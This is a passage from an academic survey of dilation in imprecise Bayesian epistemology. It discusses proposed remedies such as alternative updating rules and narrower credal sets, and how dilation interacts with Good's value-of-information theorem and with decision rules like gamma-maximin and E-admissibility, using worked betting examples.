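The argument supports guessing at random, which is different from having a credence of 1/2. Random guessing has zero expected loss even if she knows that b is 0.9. In that case her credence in heads after "match" should be 0.9, and she would win 80 cents a round on average by always guessing heads. Someone whose credence really was 1/2 would expect to do equally well by always guessing heads, so she would have no reason to use the extra coin. Using it makes sense for someone who thinks that b could be anything and fears the worst. Since b is fixed, the matched rounds will show heads at a long-run rate of b, and she will learn this rate if she sees how her guesses turn out.

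Pedersen and Wheeler concede that random guessing also has zero expected loss in the two-toss example, where they accept dilation. They say the examples differ because the first toss is epistemically relevant and the announcement is not, but the bets themselves do not distinguish the examples.

### The theorem and its repair

The same paper gives a general condition for strict dilation, based on how A and B depend on each other under members near the conditional extremes. The two-function example in the first section refuted this condition. Nielsen and Stewart traced the error to a step in the proof that needed a member whose probability for A after learning B was near the conditional minimum, but used one whose probability for A before learning B was near that value. Pedersen and Wheeler suggested in correspondence that the theorem should also have specified how near the extremes the members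 in its condition must be, as their 2015 version did. Nielsen and Stewart showed that the same example is a counterexample to that version too.

In *Dilation and Asymmetric Relevance*, Pedersen and Wheeler (2019) accepted the counterexample, in which learning whether E occurred does not dilate A, but pointed out that learning whether A occurred does dilate E. The probability range for E starts at about [0.25, 0.46] and becomes [0.20, 0.83] after learning A and [0.06, 0.89] after learning not-A. (They print 1/8 for the 0.06 figure, but the two functions give 1/18.) Ordinary dependence is symmetric, so it cannot show which way dilation runs.

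Their repaired theorem therefore compares P(A and B) with L(A)P(B) for members near the bottom of the conditional range, and with U(A)P(B) for members near the top. The theorem is correct but not very informative, because dividing P(A and B) < L(A)P(B) by P(B) gives P(A | B) < L(A), which is half of the definition of strict dilation. The condition is also another form of Wasserman and Seidenfeld's 1994 ratio test, extended beyond partitions with two outcomes.

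None of this affects the more practical part of their advice. Complete stochastic independence rules out dilation, so a person who knows that two events are independent in this sense should build it into her credal set. In the mystery coin example, however, the fair coin is independent of the mystery coin but not of the announcement.

### Changing the rule for learning

If choosing a different joint set does not solve the problem, one could still modify the updating rule or restrict which credal sets count as reasonable. Bradley and Steele examine both strategies in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*.

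The philosopher Henry Kyburg used a different rule. A person bases a probability on what she knows about frequencies in some class that includes the case, and she uses the class that gives the most precise unambiguous estimate. Fair coins land heads half the time, while the frequency of heads among matched tosses could be anything, so she keeps 1/2. By the same reasoning she keeps 4/5 for White's chocolate and 73% for Lingamneni's cancer patient.

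Strict dilation cannot occur under this rule, as Pedersen and Wheeler note, but the rule conflicts with conditioning. Under it, she must ignore more specific information whenever that information is vague enough. Seidenfeld also found a case in which information from conflicting classes still makes the estimate less precise. After "match", the rule has the problem described above, that the mystery coin's probability must be 1/2, like the fair coin's.

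*Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2021) compares member-by-member conditioning with two other updating rules. Dempster's rule sets the new upper probability of A given B at U(A and B)/U(B). The geometric rule sets the new lower probability at L(A and B)/L(B). Under either rule, the other bound is one minus the same ratio for not-A.

Among the problems that Gong and Meng revisit is that of the three prisoners. A judge has picked one of three prisoners at random for a pardon. The first prisoner asks the guard to name one of the other two who will not get it. If neither of them will, the guard chooses a name in some unknown way. The first prisoner's probability of a pardon starts at 1/3, and the rules then give the following results whichever name he hears:

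| Rule | First prisoner's probability of a pardon |
|---|---|
| Member-by-member conditioning | 0 to 1/2 |
| Dempster's rule | 1/2 |
| Geometric rule | 0 |

Conditioning dilates the prisoner's probability of being pardoned. The other two rules avoid dilation but are worse, because they lead him into trades that are certain to lose money. Under Dempster's rule, he would sell a bet on his own pardon for a third of its payoff, knowing that whatever the guard says, he will be willing to buy it back for half of its payoff. Under the geometric rule, he would buy the bet for a third of its payoff and then give it away.

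These rules don't avoid dilation in the fair coin example either. "Match" has probability 1/2 under every member of the set, so its upper and lower probabilities are equal, and both rules give the same range as conditioning.

Fischer (2025), in *Time-slice Bayesianism as a potential solution to the problem of dilation*, proposes that a person's credence at a given time depends on a fundamental prior set and all the evidence she has at that time, and is not defined as a revision of her earlier credence. Fischer argues that this removes much of the intuitive force of the counterexamples. If a person conditions the same prior set on everything she has learned, she will still have credence 1/2 without the announcement and the full range with it. She need not think that the announcement damaged an opinion, which may make the result seem less absurd, but she still has to decide how to bet once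 she has heard it.

### Choosing a smaller credal set

The other strategy is to rule out the credal sets that dilate. Density ratio sets never dilate, but they cannot represent a coin that is exactly fair and independent of everything else under every distribution in the set. In the mystery coin example, a narrower range for b makes the dilation smaller. If b lies in [0.45, 0.55], so does the fair coin's probability of heads after either announcement. The fair coin stops dilating only if the range shrinks to 1/2 or lies entirely above or below it. With b in [0.6, 0.8], the fair coin's probability of heads moves to [0.6, 0.8] after "match" and to [0.2, 0.4] after "no match". But with such a range, a second coin with a suitable known bias produces some other event that dilates, by Seidenfeld and Wasserman's Theorem 2.4.

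A smaller set also needs a justification, and she has no evidence that b is near 1/2. Vallinder discusses a similar drawback in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*. Belief inertia can leave a person unable to learn when her set includes everything compatible with the evidence. Starting from a smaller set lets her learn, but she must then give up the strong view that her evidence alone determines what she should believe.

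### Losing an opinion without using numbers

Eva and Stern's proof needs only comparisons of confidence, whereas these remedies all treat dilation as a fault in how people handle sets of probabilities. The person in their example is equally confident in heads and tails for a fair coin, and has no view on whether a second coin is more likely to land black or grey. Under their updating rule, she is at least as confident in X as in Y after learning E if and only if she was already at least as confident in "E and X" as in "E and Y".

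Suppose she learns "heads if and only if black" and is still equally confident in heads and tails. Then, before learning this, she must have been equally confident in "heads and black" and "tails and grey". Adding "heads and grey" to both shows that she was equally confident in heads and in grey. Adding "tails and black" instead shows that she was equally confident in tails and in black. Since she was equally confident in heads and tails, she was also equally confident in black and grey, which contradicts the assumption that she had no view about the colour. So she must lose her opinion about the fair coin whether she learns "heads if and only if black" or "heads if and only if grey".

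The steps that add the same possibility to both sides need a weak additivity rule, but dropping it makes things worse. Without it, if she has no view on how "heads and black" compares with "heads and grey", she loses her opinion about the fair coin when she learns only that the other coin landed grey.

Eva and Stern see three serious options. She can stop matching her confidence to known chances, stop suspending judgement about black and grey, or violate Reflection. They do not choose between these, but they suggest a way to make violating Reflection less objectionable. It seems perverse for her to ignore now that she will later judge one claim more likely than another, but if she knows only that she will have no view, she has no future judgement to ignore. They also give the obvious reply that she will lack a view because she will have responded rationally to more evidence.

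Their result does not extend to every case. They show that if the first coin is biased towards heads, she can still judge heads more likely than tails after the announcement without breaking any of their rules. A credal set can preserve that judgement too, if it is not too wide. Suppose heads has probability 0.9 on the first coin and b lies in [0.4, 0.6]. After either announcement, the range for heads is about [0.86, 0.93]. Her probability has dilated, but every member of the set still makes heads more likely than tails, so that comparison does not reflect the loss of precision.

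### Whether accuracy favours precision

Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield, in *Dilating and contracting arbitrarily*, ask whether someone who wants accurate beliefs has a reason to avoid becoming imprecise. They use "dilating" differently from the rest of this literature, to mean moving, without any new evidence, from a precise credence to a range that contains it.

They argue that the usual measures of accuracy, which score credences by their distance from the truth, cannot rule out such a move. They instead judge credences by the guesses they allow in forced choices. A person may guess an option unless every member of her credal set gives some alternative a higher probability. Suppose her credence in rain tomorrow is 0.4, and she has to guess either that it will rain or that a fair coin will land heads. She should guess heads. If she moved to [0.3, 0.7], she could also guess rain, which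 she now thinks is the worse guess. More generally, the move keeps every guess her credences now allow and always adds some that she now thinks are worse, so she has a reason not to make it.

The opposite move is permissible, because adopting the values of any member of an imprecise set does not make guesses worse in expectation, as calculated from that member. The person with the mystery coin can therefore avoid dilation by adopting b = 1/2 before the toss. But the argument equally allows her to adopt b = 0.9, in which case learning "match" would move her probability for the fair coin to 0.9. The argument therefore does not support White's principle of indifference.

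The argument does not apply directly to dilation by conditioning, because the person who hears "match" has new evidence. But a similar problem arises if she must guess either that the fair coin landed heads or that another coin, with a known 0.6 probability of heads, will land heads. Before the announcement, she should pick the other coin. After either announcement, some members of her credal set give heads on the fair coin a probability above 0.6, so she may pick the fair coin. If she does this whichever announcement she hears, her chance of being right is 0.5, when it could have been 0.6. Every member of the set assigned these same probabilities before the announcement.

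## What dilation does to decisions

If an announcement will lead someone to guess worse, she has a reason not to hear it. A theorem Good proved in 1967 implies that a person with precise credences never has such a reason if the information is free.

### Good's theorem

Good was responding to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each is correct relative to its own evidence. Good argued that a person who looks at the extra evidence can expect to choose better. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) finds forerunners of the argument in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1954 book by L. J. Savage.

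Suppose a person has to choose one of several acts, and can first see the result of an experiment if she likes. Let v(a, E) be the probability of result E multiplied by the expected value of act a given E. If she chooses without looking, she takes the same act whatever the result would have been, so the most she can expect is

max over a of [v(a, E₁) + v(a, E₂) + …].

If she looks first, she can take the best act for each result, and she expects

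[max over a of v(a, E₁)] + [max over a of v(a, E₂)] + …

The second total can't be smaller, because each term in it is at least as large as the matching term for any single act. It is larger unless one act is best whatever the result.

Bradley and Steele (2016) give a simple example in *Can free evidence be bad?*. A fair coin selects one of two urns, one holding only black marbles and the other only white, and someone draws a marble from it. A bet wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. For a person who doesn't know which urn was selected, the bet has an expected value of 1. If she will learn which urn it is before choosing, she will bet only if it is the black one, so her expectation before learning is 1.5. Learning that it is the white urn would lower her expectation from 1 to 0, but the theorem concerns the average before she looks.

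The theorem requires that looking be free, which includes not changing what the outcomes are worth to her (as being told the end of a novel would). Looking also must not affect the events that her acts depend on. Her credences must be precise, and she must be sure that she will update by conditioning, still want the same things, and maximise expected value. If the experiment has infinitely many possible results, her probabilities must also be countably additive, as Bradley notes in *Dilation and Informativeness* (2022), following Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld. This means that the probabilities of infinitely many exclusive events, listed one by one, add up to the probability that one of them occurs.

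The condition on precision fails for Seidenfeld and Wasserman's patient, whose probability of disease will go from 1/2 to [0, 1] whatever the blood test shows. They ask whether she should let the doctor run the test, and whether it could be rational to pay to prevent it. Suppose that a treatment cures the disease but harms healthy people, and is worth having at a probability of 1/2. She would take it before the test. After the test, the treatment will be certain to cure her under some members of her credal set and certain to harm her under others. If caution then leads her to refuse it, a free test will have led her to give up a treatment that had been worth having under every member of the set. Some people have accepted this. Wasserman and Seidenfeld mention that Weichselberger and Pöhlmann, who came across dilation in work on expert systems, suggested not gathering the information that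 causes it.

### Paying not to look

White's coin game shows the problem with small sums of money. Say that Mark's credence in p is [0.4, 0.6], and that he can bet on heads, winning $1.20 if the coin lands heads and losing $1 if it lands tails. Before he sees the label, every member gives heads 1/2, so the bet is worth

0.5 × $1.20 − 0.5 × $1 = +$0.10.

Once Mark sees the label, each member assigns heads the same probability as the claim facing up, so his credence in heads widens to [0.4, 0.6] whichever claim that is. The bet's expected value then ranges from −$0.12 for members that assign heads 0.4 to +$0.32 for members that assign it 0.6.

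Under gamma-maximin, he chooses the option whose lowest expected value across the credal set is highest. Once he has seen either label, the bet's lowest expected value is −$0.12 and declining is worth $0, so he declines. If he foresees this, looking is worth nothing to him and betting without looking is worth 10 cents, so he would pay up to 10 cents not to look.

Mark has worked backwards from what he will do later to what he should do now. Bradley and Steele compare this to Odysseus having his crew tie him to the mast because he knew what he would do once he heard the sirens. But Odysseus expected the song to drive him mad, whereas Mark expects only to update on a true report.

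Pedersen and Wheeler give a more extreme example in *Dilation, Disintegrations, and Delayed Decisions* (2015). A person chooses between a $1 bet at even odds, on an event with probability 1/2, and a sure loss of 50 cents. The bet's expected value is zero, so the person would take it. Learning how a particular fair coin landed dilates the event's probability to [0.1, 0.9], and the bet's lowest expected value falls to −$0.80. Under gamma-maximin, the person would now choose the sure loss.

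E-admissibility is more permissive, since it allows any option that maximises expected value under at least one member of the set. After either label, betting has the higher expected value under members that give heads a probability above 5/11, or about 0.45, and declining has at least as high an expected value under the rest, so Mark may do either.

### Whole plans and single steps

Mark could also decide before the toss what he will do after each label. There are four plans, and their expected values depend on the probability that a member gives p:

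| Plan | p at 0.4 | p at 0.5 | p at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet whatever the label says | +$0.10 | +$0.10 | +$0.10 |
| Bet only after "p" | −$0.06 | +$0.05 | +$0.16 |
| Bet only after "not p" | +$0.16 | +$0.05 | −$0.06 |
| Never bet | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Betting regardless of the label is worth 10 cents under every member of the set, because it amounts to betting on a fair coin. Gamma-maximin picks this plan, since every other plan has a lowest value of zero or less. E-admissibility permits this plan and the two plans of betting only when a particular label appears, but it rules out never betting.

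Decision theorists call choosing a whole plan in advance the normal form of a decision, and choosing step by step the extensive form. For someone with a precise credence the two forms agree, because the best plan combines the best act after each result. With a credal set they can lead to different choices. Gamma-maximin, applied one step at a time, uses a different worst case for each label: the members that give p 0.4 after "p", and those that give p 0.6 after "not p". Under members with either value, the bet has an expected loss of 12 cents on one label and an expected gain of 32 cents on the other, and no member gives it an expected loss on both. E-admissibility permits Mark to decline after "p" and permits him to decline after "not p", but it does not permit him to choose the plan of declining after both.

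Good's theorem still holds for each member of Mark's credal set taken alone. A person who gave p a precise credence of 0.6 would bet after "p" and decline after "not p", so looking would raise her expectation from 10 cents to 16. A person with a credence of exactly 0.5 would bet in any case, so the label would neither help nor harm her. Yet Mark wants to avoid the label, even though it would not be harmful under any member of his set. Bradley and Steele explain this by imagining the set as a committee. Each member would welcome the label if she could make the later choice alone. But the committee makes that choice together, and if it follows gamma-maximin, every member can foresee that it will turn the bet down.

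### White's betting objections

White raised two objections about what Mark should do if he plays many rounds. Let his credence in p be [0, 1]. On a liberal rule, he may take a bet if at least one member favours it. He may then bet on every toss at terrible odds, winning $1 on heads and losing $2 on tails, because after either label some members make heads almost certain. The coin is fair, so on average he gets

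0.5 × $1 − 0.5 × $2 = −$0.50 a toss.

Under a conservative rule, he may take a bet only if it has positive expected value under every member. He must therefore refuse a bet on heads that would win him $2 or lose him $1, because whichever label he sees, tails is almost certain under some members. Taking this bet every time would have earned him an average of 50 cents a toss.

Planning in advance answers both objections. A plan to take the bad bet whichever label he gets is worth −$0.50 under every member, so even the liberal rule forbids it when he could choose never to bet. The same plan for the good bet is worth +$0.50 under every member, so even the conservative rule allows it.

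The liberal rule still allows Mark to take the bad bet after one label but not the other. If he bets only when he sees "p", he wins every bet if p is true and loses every bet if p is false. He is therefore gambling on p, and nothing he knows implies that he will lose money.

### Keeping to the plan

A plan helps only if Mark follows it. Once he has seen "p", his credence in heads is [0.4, 0.6], and the bet's lowest expected value is −$0.12. The members of his credal set that give this value also give the bet an expected value of $0.32 if the label is "not p", but he now knows that it isn't. Under gamma-maximin he now prefers to decline, so he needs a reason to follow the plan and bet anyway.

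Elga (2010) argues in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* that there is no such reason. In the example, which involves no learning, a person whose credence in rain is [0.1, 0.8] is offered two bets in quick succession. The first loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't, and the second wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But each bet has negative expected value under some members, so permissive rules let her refuse both, and Elga thinks that no perfectly rational person would do that. As in Mark's case, different members justify the two refusals, and taking both bets has a higher expected value than refusing both under every member. Elga's case is worse in one way, because the person makes both refusals and forgoes a certain $5, while Mark sees only one label and forgoes 10 cents on average.

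When she refuses the first bet, she could avoid the problem by planning to accept the second. Elga objects that someone who cares only about money has no reason to stick to the plan. If she had never heard of the first bet, she would be free to refuse the second, and the first bet makes no difference to what the second will pay. Elga considers a bare rule against breaking plans about as plausible as a superstition.

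The objection carries over to White's game. A latecomer with the same credences as Mark might see the label "p" and get the same offer without having had a chance to plan. If the latecomer may decline, it is hard to see why Mark must bet. Defenders of resolute choice, such as David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, reply that a rational person sometimes keeps to a plan because people who do so fare better. In White's game, people who keep to the plan fare better by 10 cents a round.

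What Mark gives up by following the plan depends on the decision rule. Under gamma-maximin, he has to act against his own ranking of the options once he has seen the label. Under E-admissibility, betting is still permissible then, so following the plan only means choosing one of the permissible options.

Sarah Moss replied to Elga in 2015 that someone with an imprecise credence must identify with a precise value within the range whenever she acts, but can rationally identify with another value later (Lennertz 2022, *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*). In Moss's example, a woman cannot tell whether her mother would be happier living with her or with her sister. One day she refuses to swap five bus tickets for 5,000 air miles, because her mother would use the tickets. The next day she reconsiders where her mother will live, and refuses to swap 5,000 miles for six tickets. Making both swaps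 would have gained her a ticket, but Moss thinks she has just changed her mind. People can't usually change their minds like this from one moment to the next, so refusing both of Elga's bets would normally be irrational.

If Mark identifies with one value for p before the toss and keeps it, he chooses as a person with a precise credence would, so by Good's theorem looking will do him no harm. The problem returns if seeing the label may change that value. For him to decline whichever label he saw, he would have to act on a value below 5/11 after seeing "p" and above 6/11 after seeing "not p".

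### Ignoring information or refusing it

In *When Ignorance Is Bliss* (2004), Peter Grünwald and Joseph Halpern argue that a person should sometimes ignore what she has learned. In one of their cases, she knows the exact probability of the event that matters to her but has no idea how that event depends on what she is about to observe. The plan with the best worst case is then to ignore what she observes.

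The same reasoning applies to Mark. Under the members with p = 0.5, the label is independent of heads, so no plan can be worth more than the 10 cents he gets by betting without looking. The worst case of any plan is therefore at most 10 cents, and betting without looking is worth 10 cents under every member. By Seidenfeld and Wasserman's Theorem 2.1, a closed and convex credal set has a member with this independence whenever a two-outcome experiment dilates an event. So if the event starts with a precise probability and the payoffs depend only on that event, no plan has a better worst case than ignoring the experiment's result.

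For the patient, this means taking the treatment whatever the blood test shows. Ignoring the test is cheaper than paying to prevent it, but it seems to conflict with Rudolf Carnap's principle of total evidence, which says that people should base their probabilities on everything they know. (Good thought that his theorem justified this principle. Bradley and Steele think it supports only the separate advice to gather free evidence.) The patient can follow the principle by letting the result change her beliefs and ignoring it only when she acts, but then she again needs a reason to keep to her plan.

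Bradley and Steele assume that a person chooses step by step, without relying on a plan, and treats her later choices as beyond her present control. They look for the decision rule that works best under those conditions and choose maximality, which permits an option unless some alternative is better under every probability function in the set. For a single bet like Mark's, maximality permits the same options as E-admissibility.

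This rule will allow Mark to bet or decline after each label, so he can't predict what he will do, and looking has a range of values even under a single member. If a member gives p 0.6, the range runs from −$0.06, if he bets only after "not p", to +$0.16, if he bets only after "p". Bradley and Steele let him reject an option only if some alternative is better under every member and at every value in these ranges. Looking always passes this test, because the top of each member's range is what Mark would get by making the best choices under that member, and by Good's theorem this is at least as much as he would get without looking. The rule therefore never requires him to pay to avoid the label.

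The rule does permit him to pay not to look. If he pays 15 cents and then bets, the result has an expected value of −$0.05 under every member. This is above −$0.06, the lowest expected value for looking, so he may do it. He may pay up to 16 cents, even though the bet is worth only 10. Bradley and Steele accept that the rule permits paying to avoid free evidence, and prefer it to rules that require it. They add that earlier work had shown that no rule for imprecise credences does better in this respect.

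Pedersen and Wheeler point to a rule that does respect the value of free information. The rule applies E-admissibility and then settles any remaining choice by the least informative member of the set. For Mark, this would presumably be a member that assigns p a probability of 0.5, so he would always bet. But he would then bet as White's principle of indifference recommends. Elga objects to all rules of this kind because he thinks it would be strange for evidence to fix exact betting odds when it is too vague to fix an exact probability.

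*Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld 2008) examines a decision much like Mark's and finds that gamma-maximin can lead a person to pay to avoid free information. Seidenfeld blames gamma-maximin for this, not dilation. A similar problem arises with precise credences, and Pedersen and Wheeler ask why people don't treat it in the same way. Suppose a woman gives E probability 1/2 and will be told a positive whole number. If E is true, the number n comes up with probability 1/2ⁿ. If E is false, every number is equally likely, which is possible only if each has probability zero and the probabilities are not countably additive. Whatever number she hears, she will become certain of E. She must choose between betting $1 against E at even odds and losing 50 cents for certain. Without the number she would bet, since the bet's expected value is zero. After hearing any number she would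 expect to lose the whole dollar by betting, so she would take the certain loss. Foreseeing this, she would pay up to 50 cents to choose without hearing the number, even though she maximises expected value.

The usual response to this case is to require countable additivity, which changes the probabilities and leaves the decision rule alone. Pedersen and Wheeler think it is unjustified to treat the two cases differently. They conclude that Good's advice is not a general requirement of rationality, and that whether to follow it depends on a person's beliefs, values and goals. But Good's proof breaks down at different points in the two cases. In the number example, every result will raise her credence in E from 1/2 to 1, so her later credences don't average to her present one, and the proof fails even for a single probability function. In White's game, the proof holds for every member of Mark's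 credal set, and the problem arises only when a decision rule combines them, which gives Seidenfeld some grounds for blaming the rule.
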